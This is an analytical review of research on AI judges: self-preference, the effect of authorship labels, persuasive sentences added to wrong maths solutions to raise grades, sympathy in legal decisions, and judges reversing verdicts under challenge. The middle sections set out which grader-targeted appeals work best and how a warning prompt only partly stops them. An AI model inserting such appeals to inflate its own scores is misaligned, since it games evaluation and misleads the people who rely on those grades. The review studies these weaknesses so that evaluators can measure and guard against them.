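Earlier researchers often measured self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and counted any vote for it as bias. A judge that couldn't tell and picked at random would score 50% on that measure. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each question on which the judge's answer lost, they found another model whose answer also lost to the same opponent and put that answer in its place. The self-preference on question *x* is then

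$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,o_J,o_R)-s(x,o_K,o_R),$$

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers, *o*ᴶ is its own losing answer, *o*ᴷ the substitute and *o*ᴿ the opponent's. If the judge is as likely to fall for a stranger's bad answer as for its own, the difference is zero.

One control for self-preference compares the chance a judge gives its own inferior answers of winning with the chance it gives other models' inferior answers. Across four earlier studies with 37,448 pairs in all, this control removed 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. On general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On CNN news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49.2% chance, 17.8 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries.

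That average understates the remaining bias in judges that still favour themselves. It matches the mean over the 50 experiments other than the news summaries, and it includes reductions of more than 100%, so self-critical judges offset those that favour themselves. Llama 3.2 3B's bias on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 18.7 to −12.6 points, which counts as a 167% reduction. On the same test, Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3 points of its original 65.4-point bias, and the largest Qwen model kept 19.3 of 62.0. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias. Some bias also remained on translation, truthfulness and general instructions, where other models rather than people had decided which answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists, but they argue that most earlier measurements of it were unsound.

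### Text that a label calls the judge's own

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test by having models select story ingredients instead of writing prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and did so 30 times. The models then rated the resulting sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model had recognizable habits, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

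When the sets had no labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own sets higher on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a model that accounted for each judge's harshness and the quality of each chooser's sets, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The average self-preference fell to 0.003, though individual judges still varied a good deal.

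They then matched sets that a judge had scored about equally and described each one, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other, and who had really chosen the set made no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. Six both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the latter.

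The effect also appeared in research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10. But it lowered feasibility scores, so the label doesn't raise scores on every criterion. The practical risk is greatest when a developer tells a model that a draft is its own and asks the model to grade or revise it.

### Recognition, familiarity or real quality

One explanation for self-preference is that judges recognize their own writing and favour it because it is theirs. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly. The label experiment shows that telling judges who wrote a text is enough to change their scores, but it doesn't show that judges work out who wrote it when they aren't told.

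*Familiarity* needs no idea of self. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as in effect equating quality with how likely the wording is. The usual measure of this is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big),$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *n* tokens before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and less predictable text scores higher. A judge's own text usually has low perplexity for that judge, and text by a related model probably does too. Familiarity would therefore explain why GPT and Claude judges favour their relatives, and perhaps why models like one another's product descriptions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which found that response style and a judge's later training data both affect self-preference, is compatible with this.

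*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models prefer their own answers more, and that much of this preference is for answers that are objectively better. The rest, which is harmful, was concentrated on questions that the judge itself had got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that much of this harmful preference is guessing.

Quality and guesswork seem to account for most of what researchers used to call self-preference, and familiarity is a plausible cause of the general preference for machine-written text. None of these explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks down its own answers. Yang and colleagues suggest over-correction as the cause but did not test it.

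### One verdict where readers are divided

AI judges can also share a preference for one kind of machine writing over another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing the sources. The AI judge combined Llama and Qwen models, none of which had written any of the stories, so self-preference can't be involved.

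The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave it 55.2% of their votes. In the 20 DeepSeek pairs, the judge chose R1's story 19 times, but the students gave it only 42.9% of their votes.

This comparison exaggerates the contrast a little because it counts pairs for the judge but individual votes for people. If each vote independently had a 55.2% chance of going to the reasoning model, a majority of seven readers would favour that model in about 61% of pairs, still far below the judge's 98%.

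Two students made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and individual students chose the reasoning model in anywhere from 37% to 80% of pairs. So most pairs had no settled human verdict for the judge to match. Because a judge must still choose, a firm verdict on one such pair is not a sign of bias. But a judge with no systematic preference would have spread its verdicts across both kinds of model.

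The researchers had chosen the judge's components for their agreement with human ratings of older stories, whose quality varied much more. Good agreement on easy comparisons evidently doesn't guarantee good agreement on close ones. The judge's preference was partly for short sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The DeepSeek models barely differed in sentence length, though, so something else must explain the preference there. Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because the reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity for one of the Llama judges.

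### Whether people have a counterpart

People favour their own groups, and language models can too. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had been through only the first stage of training, and some that had been trained further, favoured the group they were speaking for and disparaged others. Models may have learned this habit from human text, which could also explain the higher scores for "your own selection", although completing a sentence about a group is very different from grading.

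Labels also affect people's ratings. A label attributing the text to a human moved them by 3% of the scale's range on health answers and by up to 24% on fallacious arguments. The effect of the "own" label in Chae and colleagues' main experiment is comparable, at about 7% of the range.

When text isn't labelled as human-written or AI-written, there is little sign that people prefer human prose as such. Laurito and colleagues' human research assistants mostly chose the human-written product descriptions, but they chose GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries more often than not. A general preference for human writing should have favoured the human-written text in all three categories.

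No experiment described here had people judge their own writing against a stranger's, and a blind test would be difficult because people remember what they wrote. People paid to compare AI answers wrote neither answer, so they can't favor their own text. An AI judge often can, for example when it ranks its own developer's model against competitors. Self-preference matters most in such mixed comparisons. When a model in training grades only its own answers, as DeepSeek's does, a bonus that every answer receives doesn't change their ranking, and a general preference for certain kinds of machine-written prose matters more.

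## Appeals aimed at the grader

An *appeal to the grader* is a sentence that tries to win over the evaluator with a request, flattery or reassurance, without adding any substance to the answer. Students make such appeals when they mention how hard they worked or say that a tutor has already checked the solution.

*Can You Trick the Grader?*, by researchers at Seoul National University and LG AI Research, tested such appeals on mathematics. An appeal can't make a wrong solution correct, so it gives a judge no good reason to raise the score.

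### Seven appeals on wrong solutions

The researchers took questions from six collections of maths problems, ranging from elementary arithmetic to university level. They used up to 100 from each, though the AMC, a set of American competition problems, had only 40. GPT-4o wrote a faulty solution to every question in the voice of a student who believed it was right. The faults were slips in arithmetic, bad reasoning or misused notation. The researchers checked that they could follow the reasoning in each solution.

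The researchers then added one of seven kinds of appeal and left the rest of the solution unchanged. Fourteen AI judges from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision. The judges had to return only the number.

The four judges in the main results are GPT-4o, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each judge scored six sets of problems, so each appeal has 24 cases, where a case is one judge's average score on one set.

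| Appeal | What the added sentence claims | Cases where the score rose | Average over those cases | Average over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The author took care to be clear and hopes for fair credit in return | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | The grader has given similar solutions high marks before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | A model built for logic will naturally agree | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
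| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The grader is expert enough to see the merit | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The solution has flaws, but the author tried hard | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

(For flattery, the paper's text gives 16 cases, but its scores show 17.)

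The consistency appeal is a made-up claim that the judge gave similar solutions high marks in the past. A judge that grades each answer in a fresh call can't check this. This appeal had the largest effect of the seven. Commitment, a closely related principle, was also among the strongest in Meincke and colleagues' compliance experiments.

Flattering the grader had very little effect, whereas flattering the user worked well on AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. The two tests differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

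### How large the effect is

The published averages are in the fourth column, and they count only the cases where the score rose. That makes any appeal look effective, including one that does nothing. Suppose an appeal has no real effect, and the measured change *X* varies from case to case around zero with a standard deviation *s*. About half the cases will show a rise, and for a bell-shaped distribution the average of those rises is

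$$E[X \mid X>0]=s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,s.$$

With a standard deviation of 2%, an appeal with no effect would show an average "success" of 1.6%. This is why the majority and pity appeals have positive published averages, although both lowered scores overall across the 24 cases.

The two calculations can give different averages, as they do for the larger Qwen judge, which has 72 billion parameters. When the solutions carried an authority appeal, its scores on the six sets changed by +0.6%, +1.0%, +1.1%, +2.7%, +1.1% and −1.3%. The average is about +0.9%, or +1.3% without the one decrease. The consistency appeal raised the score on every set, by 3.2%, 5.1%, 3.0%, 3.3%, 4.0% and 5.4%, so the average is +4.0% in both calculations. On the five-point scale, the authority appeal raised scores by about 0.03 points on average, and the consistency appeal by about 0.13.

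The paper's abstract reports inflation of up to 8% "on average". In the main results, a rise of 8.0% occurs only once, when a consistency appeal raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for the 40 AMC problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Over all six sets, the same appeal raised that judge's scores by 4.9%. Some of the weaker judges' scores rose more. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model, gave AMC solutions an average score 52.9% higher when they claimed an expert's approval, but the rise was only 2.6% to 5.2% on the other five sets. The 52.9% rise is an outlier on the smallest set, so it is a poor guide to other results.

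*Can You Trick the Grader?* concludes that all 14 judges are vulnerable because each gave a higher score in response to an appeal in at least some cases, but hardly any judge could pass that test. GPT-4o gave a higher score in 14 of its 42 cases, yet its scores fell by an average of 0.7% over all 42. On average, appeals lowered the scores given by four of the 14 judges, including GPT-4o.

The majority appeal backfired most with GPT-4o, which gave solutions containing it lower scores on all six sets, by 4.5% on average. GPT-4o may have recognized the claim as manipulation and resisted it, as models did in Meincke and colleagues' experiments. But all the solutions were wrong, so any lower score looks like good judgment. The experiment can't show whether the appeal would also lower the score of a correct solution, which would equally mean the judge had been swayed.

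Model size alone gave little protection. Across all the appeals, scores rose by an average of 2.6% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 3.1% for the middle one and 1.1% for the largest.

The judges' ordinary errors were much larger than the effects of these appeals. Without an appeal, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of 4.15 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.05. Some credit is legitimate, because the instructions also asked about clarity and completeness. On average, a wrong solution scored 1.1 points higher with the more lenient judge, more than three times the largest effect of any single appeal in the main results. A shift of 0.13 points matters mainly when two answers would otherwise score almost the same.

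### Two appeals at once, paired answers and a warning

The researchers ran their remaining tests on a single judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They tried all 21 pairs of appeals and published the ten most effective. Combining consistency with identity raised scores the most, by an average of 7.8%, or 0.27 points. Separately, these two appeals had raised this judge's scores by 2.4% and 1.5%. All ten published pairs raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, which is hard to explain by the selection of the top ten. But two appeals also add two sentences to a solution, and the researchers did not test how much other added text would have raised scores.

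For the comparison test, they used 100 questions from MATH, one of the six sets, with two solutions to each. They added appeals only to solution A and showed the judge every pair in both orders.

| Appeal added to A | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 41.0% | 23.0% |
| Consistency | 42.0% | 40.5% | 17.5% |
| Identity | 41.5% | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| Authority | 41.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
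| Majority | 41.0% | 42.0% | 17.0% |
| Reciprocity | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Pity | 35.5% | 45.0% | 19.5% |

Most of the appeals raised Solution A's share of wins by about five points and hardly changed B's, so they mostly turned ties into wins for A. A consistency appeal added a net 12 wins in 200 comparisons, which suggests that it works mainly where the judge had no firm preference. The paper describes the change as overturning the ranking, which is true of the totals, but A had been behind by only ten comparisons in 200.

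Finally, the researchers told the judge to "ignore any attempts to persuade you for a higher score" and to grade only the quality of the solution. This warning partly reduced the effect of the consistency and pity appeals, but not of the identity or reciprocity appeals. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to strengthen their effect, because the judge repeated the appeals' claims in its justification.

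The researchers conclude that prompting doesn't solve the problem, but they tested the warning on appeals that had barely raised the judge's scores. On the MATH questions, the identity and reciprocity appeals had each raised this judge's average from 3.57 to 3.59. Removing a 0.02-point rise would have been hard to detect and would have mattered little. The combined appeals would have been a better test, since the most effective of them raised the average on the same questions by 7.4%.

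### Two missing controls

The study has no neutral control sentence, such as the "Thanks for reading!" that Wan and colleagues added to web pages. Some of the rise with every appeal may therefore come from the extra words rather than persuasion.

The wording of the appeals also makes it hard to compare emotion with reason. Following Aristotle, the researchers class reciprocity, flattery and pity as appeals to emotion. But most of the reciprocity sentences also state that the solution is clear, accurate or well organized, and clarity was one of the judge's scoring criteria. All five versions of the pity appeal admit that the solution has weaknesses. One concedes that it "may not be flawless", which was true of every solution in the study. A judge that gives a lower score after reading such an admission may be treating it as evidence about the solution's quality. Pity came last of the seven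 appeals, but the study doesn't show whether it would have done better without the admission.

No human graders took part either. *Can You Trick the Grader?* suggests that people, unlike models, may have the training to recognize persuasive tactics and discount them. That is plausible for an experienced examiner, but the study did not test it. A teacher who read the same sentence might raise the score by less than 3%, or by much more. The ranking of the appeals by strength might also differ for people, and the inheritance view depends on that ranking as much as on the size of any one effect.

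Some of the appeals would have to change before they could be used on people. Of the four most effective, one describes the grader as "a logic-based model", and another is based on the grader having praised similar work, though a person would usually know whether they had. Part of what the study measured may therefore depend on the grader being a machine. Some texts are also written to exploit machine graders, and *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) points out that at least some of these would not work on a person at all.

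A human version of the experiment would also have to be large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of scores needed for each version of the solutions as

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where *δ* is the difference to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a shift of 0.13 takes about 950 scores with the appeal and 950 without. Having the same graders mark many solutions would reduce that number. Effects of this size do occur in people, as the source labels in Sun and colleagues' health study showed.

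### A sympathetic defendant

An experiment on courts provides a closer match between people and a model. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

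The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. With only 31 judges, that figure is imprecise. If it means percentage points, the gap is about seven of the roughly 15 judges who saw each defendant, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 points. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like. The AI judges in *The Silent Judge* likewise did not mention the source labels that had influenced them.

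Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students who had done the experiment behaved the same way, so they differed from the judges just as GPT-4o did, and a single prediction for all humans would be too broad. People paid to grade AI answers might be more like the students, because they work from written guidelines and often lack years of experience to weigh against them, but this is a guess, since the experiment did not include them.

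Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the federal judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The result fits the maths study, where pity had little effect and GPT-4o lowered its average score by 1.8% after reading a pity appeal. The tests differ in that a defendant's story is part of the facts of a case, while a student's plea is a message to the grader. Still, in both tests GPT-4o was not swayed by something that sways at least some people, which is evidence for the robustness view on emotional appeals.

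### The follow-up with GPT-5

In *Silicon Formalism* (January 2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a different human experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car-accident case. Some judges had to apply a firm rule and others a looser standard that weighs several factors. The researchers again varied which party was more sympathetic.

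GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the human judges often did not. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions.

The follow-up shows that GPT-5 applies rules more reliably than federal judges do, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is less swayed by sympathy. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of a sympathy effect in their 61 judges. They did find some bias towards plaintiffs, according to their summary on the website Conflict of Laws. The evidence that sympathy sways judges comes from the smaller war-crimes experiment, which used a different kind of case.

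### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran doubt that the human departures from the law are faults. In *Judge AI*, they asked whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge, and noted that most people would not consider the students it resembled qualified to be judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, goes further and describes such departures as "essential features" of judging. It suggests that AI could be valuable where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud judgment, but Posner and Saran added their own comment that they doubt there are many such cases. In the follow-up, they counted any departure from the law as an error, for consistency with the human study, but warned that a judge who departs from a loose standard may be using the discretion it grants.

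Posner returned to the point in a lecture in April 2026. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that models learn the official story of the law from published opinions, which leave out much of what moves judges. If so, models would learn how judges justify their decisions but not how they reach them. In the 2016 experiment, for example, anyone who read only the judges' written reasons would conclude that the defendant's character had played no part.

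The objection matters less for mathematics, where an author's hard luck clearly has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. In law, people can disagree about whether the judges were swayed or were responding to something that ought to count. Much of what AI judges grade lies between the two. In a short story, for example, emotional force is part of the quality.

Models may depend more than people on being told whether to decide by law or by justice. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rules against what seemed fair in the circumstances. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Posner and Saran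 had been unable to make GPT-4o less rigid by prompting it to consider sympathy for a litigant. Similar prompts had some effect in Katz and Zamir's experiments, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

Katz and Zamir also found that providing precedents had little effect on the models, whereas GPT-4o deferred to precedent in the war-crimes case. The two studies used different cases, and a precedent may add little when the rule is already clear.

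The results in both law and mathematics may arise because models resist appeals unrelated to their grading criteria but give some weight to appeals that look like evidence on those criteria. A plea for pity gives a maths grader no reason to think the solution is right, whereas an expert's approval or a record of high marks for similar work would, if true. GPT-4o fits this explanation only partly. The consistency appeal raised its scores by 1.7% on average, but the claim that an expert had checked the solution lowered them by 1%, and the claim that 93% of people agreed lowered them most of all.

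## Skilled argument and the judge's own beliefs

A judge should always ignore a plea for sympathy in a maths solution. Arguments are harder to handle, because a judge should be open to changing its mind after a good one without simply siding with whoever argues most skilfully. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe this as a tension in any court. The parties' right to a hearing means little unless their arguments can affect the outcome, but the decision should still be the judge's own.

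If a question has a known answer, testers can tell a judge that is *convinced* by good reasons from one that is merely swayed by comparing how often it abandons wrong verdicts and right ones:

$$D=P(\text{change}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{right}).$$

A judge that responds to good reasons has a high *D*. *D* is zero for a judge that never changes its verdict (0 − 0) and for one that always gives in (1 − 1). In contested cases, where competent people disagree, there is no answer key, so testers have to vary who argues, what they argue or the order of the arguments, and infer from the pattern of verdicts what the judge was responding to.

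### Appeal cases argued by AI advocates

Suttle and Lillis used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each had at least one dissenting judge, which they took as a sign that experts could reasonably disagree. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument for each side and named the winner. The two arguments came from different models.

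Each advocate argued either side at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy would give each of them about half the wins. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, the judge's persuadability is

$$p=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

An advocate that wins 75% of the time gives a *p* of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across judges, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of cases. The paper gives the upper figure as 71%, but its highest *p* is 0.2008, which corresponds to 70%. In the most lopsided match-ups, typically GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

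A judge that tossed a coin would still score about 54% on this measure, because "stronger" means whichever advocate won more often, and each pair met about 100 times per judge.

The least persuadable judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model set to reason as little as possible, but two further tests suggest it was not the most independent. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the arguments, its verdict changed 58% of the time, at least as often as if it had decided by coin toss. When it first decided a case without arguments and then read only GPT-5.1's argument for the other side, it changed its verdict in 82% of trials. Both arguments seem to have swayed it so easily that their effects cancelled out.

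For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, swapping the order of the two sides changed 11% to 18% of verdicts, and a one-sided argument changed 7% to 19%. Most of the other judges were swayed by a one-sided argument at least 70% of the time. The difference was smaller when both sides argued, where larger models were only somewhat less persuadable, with several exceptions. The large commercial models do seem to judge independently, but an 11% reversal rate from order alone would still be a concern in a court.

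### Better advocate or better argument

GPT-5.1 may have made better arguments than GPT-4o, in which case the judges were right to prefer them. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from presentation by having each advocate write with and without a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If content matters, the summary should help. They set each of two advocates against itself, one version with the summary and one without, before four judges. The version with the summary won more often in all eight contests, but mostly by small margins, winning 51% to 59% of the time for GPT-5.1 and 56% to 68% for GPT-4o. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.

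The benefit was larger for the weaker advocate, as expected if it had been missing good points. But real lawyers' best arguments fell far short of closing the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so either GPT-5.1 used the same points better or its wording accounted for part of the gap.

As an outside check, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both picked GPT-5.1's arguments most often (66% and 59% of the time), as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so they can't settle which argument in a particular pair was better.

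The number of arguments had opposite effects on different judges. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate that made more points, whereas Gemini 3 Pro gave that advocate only 43% to 45% of the wins. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments were more persuaded by conversations with more checkable claims, so on this point the Qwen models look more human than Gemini does. (The counts are rough: when two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions, they agreed on one.)

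An advocate model's own views can also affect its persuasiveness and the quality of its arguments in opposite ways. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already favoured, but their arguments against those positions got higher ratings for quality.

The figure for human judges is unknown. Suttle and Lillis leave a comparison with senior lawyers and judges to future work. The graduates' 59% to 66% can't stand in for it, because they were choosing the better argument. Deciding the case would also have involved the facts and their own view of the law. The human figure is presumably above 50%, since clients pay a lot for good lawyers. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even split would take about 200 decisions, or six or seven cases for each of 31 judges, the number who took part in the war-crimes experiment on sympathy.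 That would be expensive but feasible.

### The same arguments put to people and models

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people and models on everyday common sense. GPT-4o argued for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People and 17 models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5. The arguments added no real evidence and only pointed out circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, such as a bedroom being shared.

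The table shows how much the ratings changed compared with ratings given without any argument, averaged over the study's two sets of questions.

| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Wrong | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against | Right | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Both | Wrong | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |
| Both | Right | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |

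Arguments for a wrong answer shifted the models' ratings about twice as far as people's, although both started from similar ratings. The researchers had chosen GPT-4o to write the arguments because human readers found its arguments the most believable, which should have increased the effect on people. Models from other developers shifted almost as far as OpenAI's, so self-preference is not needed to explain the result. Hearing both sides removed most of the shift towards wrong answers. It protected confidence in right answers much less, and people lost more of that confidence than models did.

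All these models are from early 2025 or before. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.5, on arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. Chen and colleagues paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked the models, playing the original poster, whether each reply would change their view.

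The models agreed with the posters only slightly better than chance, with Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.08 and 0.18. GPT-5.5 scored highest. Each label records one person's reaction, and another person might have predicted it no better, so these scores don't show that models are unlike people in general. For comparison, Suttle and Lillis's two law graduates scored 0.12 against each other on a different task.

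Across thousands of replies, longer ones and those with links did better with both people and models. People were more persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive wording helped persuade people but not models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though only about 60 replies were of this kind. Models gave more weight than people did to personal experience, expertise and cited authorities, at least when a reply combined these with other kinds of appeal. The results for pity and authority in the maths experiment were similar.

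All eight models were harder to persuade when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong acceptances fell from 37.6% of all judgments to 8.6%, but its wrong rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, so it made about as many mistakes overall. An AI judge normally grades as an observer, so experiments that ask a model to play the person being persuaded may overstate how easily the same model is swayed when grading.

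### Scores that follow the conclusion

A judge can also resist a good argument because it rejects the conclusion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were, from 1 to 7. One model gave the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can" a 6, praising its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contained no evidence. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

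Every model gave higher scores to bare claims that fitted its training than to the opposite claims, by up to 3.4 points on average. A bare claim that a model had learned to accept could also score higher than a well-made argument against it. Telling the judges to rate only the rhetoric, whether or not they agreed, did not remove the gap. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the judge noted the lack of evidence in its reasoning but still gave a high score. One judge gave a sentence 6 out of 7 for expressing a "generally accepted truth".

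The word "persuasive" might explain some of this, since a model predicting readers' reactions could reasonably give a high score to a sentence they already believe. But the models showed the same preference when they marked essays. When two essays were equally well written, they gave the one with a harmful conclusion a lower score, though the size of the penalty varied widely. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, took off 3.40 points, GPT-4o mini took off 2.76, and Llama 3.1 8B took off only 0.24.

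In these examples, the favoured conclusion was also the true or decent one, so the apparent bias could be accuracy. To test that, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a copy of the open model OLMo 3 on 1,002 documents that praised him. The score it gave "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score it gave a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most extreme cases, and the average shifts were between 1 and 1.7 points.

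The experiment shows that a belief acquired in training can change how a model scores an argument. It doesn't show that the belief was unreasonable. A person who had read a thousand flattering biographies of Soriel Anvik would also readily accept praise of Anvik, but should still be able to see that "Soriel Anvik is smart" isn't an argument.

People have a similar weakness. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) found that the political and religious ideology of people reading online debates mattered more than the debaters' language in determining who persuaded them. Unlike the AI judges, those readers were not told to set their beliefs aside. The human raters who gave both bleach sentences a 1 also had an easy task, because neither sentence contained reasoning they could have overrated. A closer test would have people on both sides of an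 issue mark the same essays.

AI judges and human raters would probably fail differently, because people on a varied panel disagree about politics and religion, while models may share beliefs from their training.

Whether a judge should hold to its own beliefs depends on the task. Zahraei and colleagues also gave judges documents supporting false claims and asked for a verdict based on the document. Gemma 2 9B overrode the document on the great majority of the claims. This would be useful in a fact-checker, but a judge asked to mark against a supplied source fails to follow instructions when it does this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges' own knowledge also caused errors when they marked answers against a reference, and that common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem.

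### Verdicts challenged afterwards

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested what happens when someone disputes a judge's verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compared 100 pairs of answers. Of 200 verdicts, 2 changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, and 74% reversed when the challenge cited experts who disagreed.

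With human preferences as the answer key, these judges abandoned 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. *D* was therefore only 0.09, which means that by this measure they responded very little to reasons. Because most of their initial verdicts were right, 64% of the reversals were from right to wrong.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts reversed, and the share matching the favoured answer fell slightly, from 51.3% to 49.4%. These figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenger disagreed with them and about 21% when the challenger agreed. A judge that was following the challenger's argument would reverse far more often when the challenger disagreed.

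These judges may have treated any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake. But the 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the main test, because the challenger argued against the verdict in both. The wording or the sample may have differed. Until someone explains the gap, the 49% is best read as what a determined challenger can achieve under unfavourable conditions, not as a typical rate. Dutta and Moharir had no human raters, so we also don't know how often a person would back down when told that experts disagreed.

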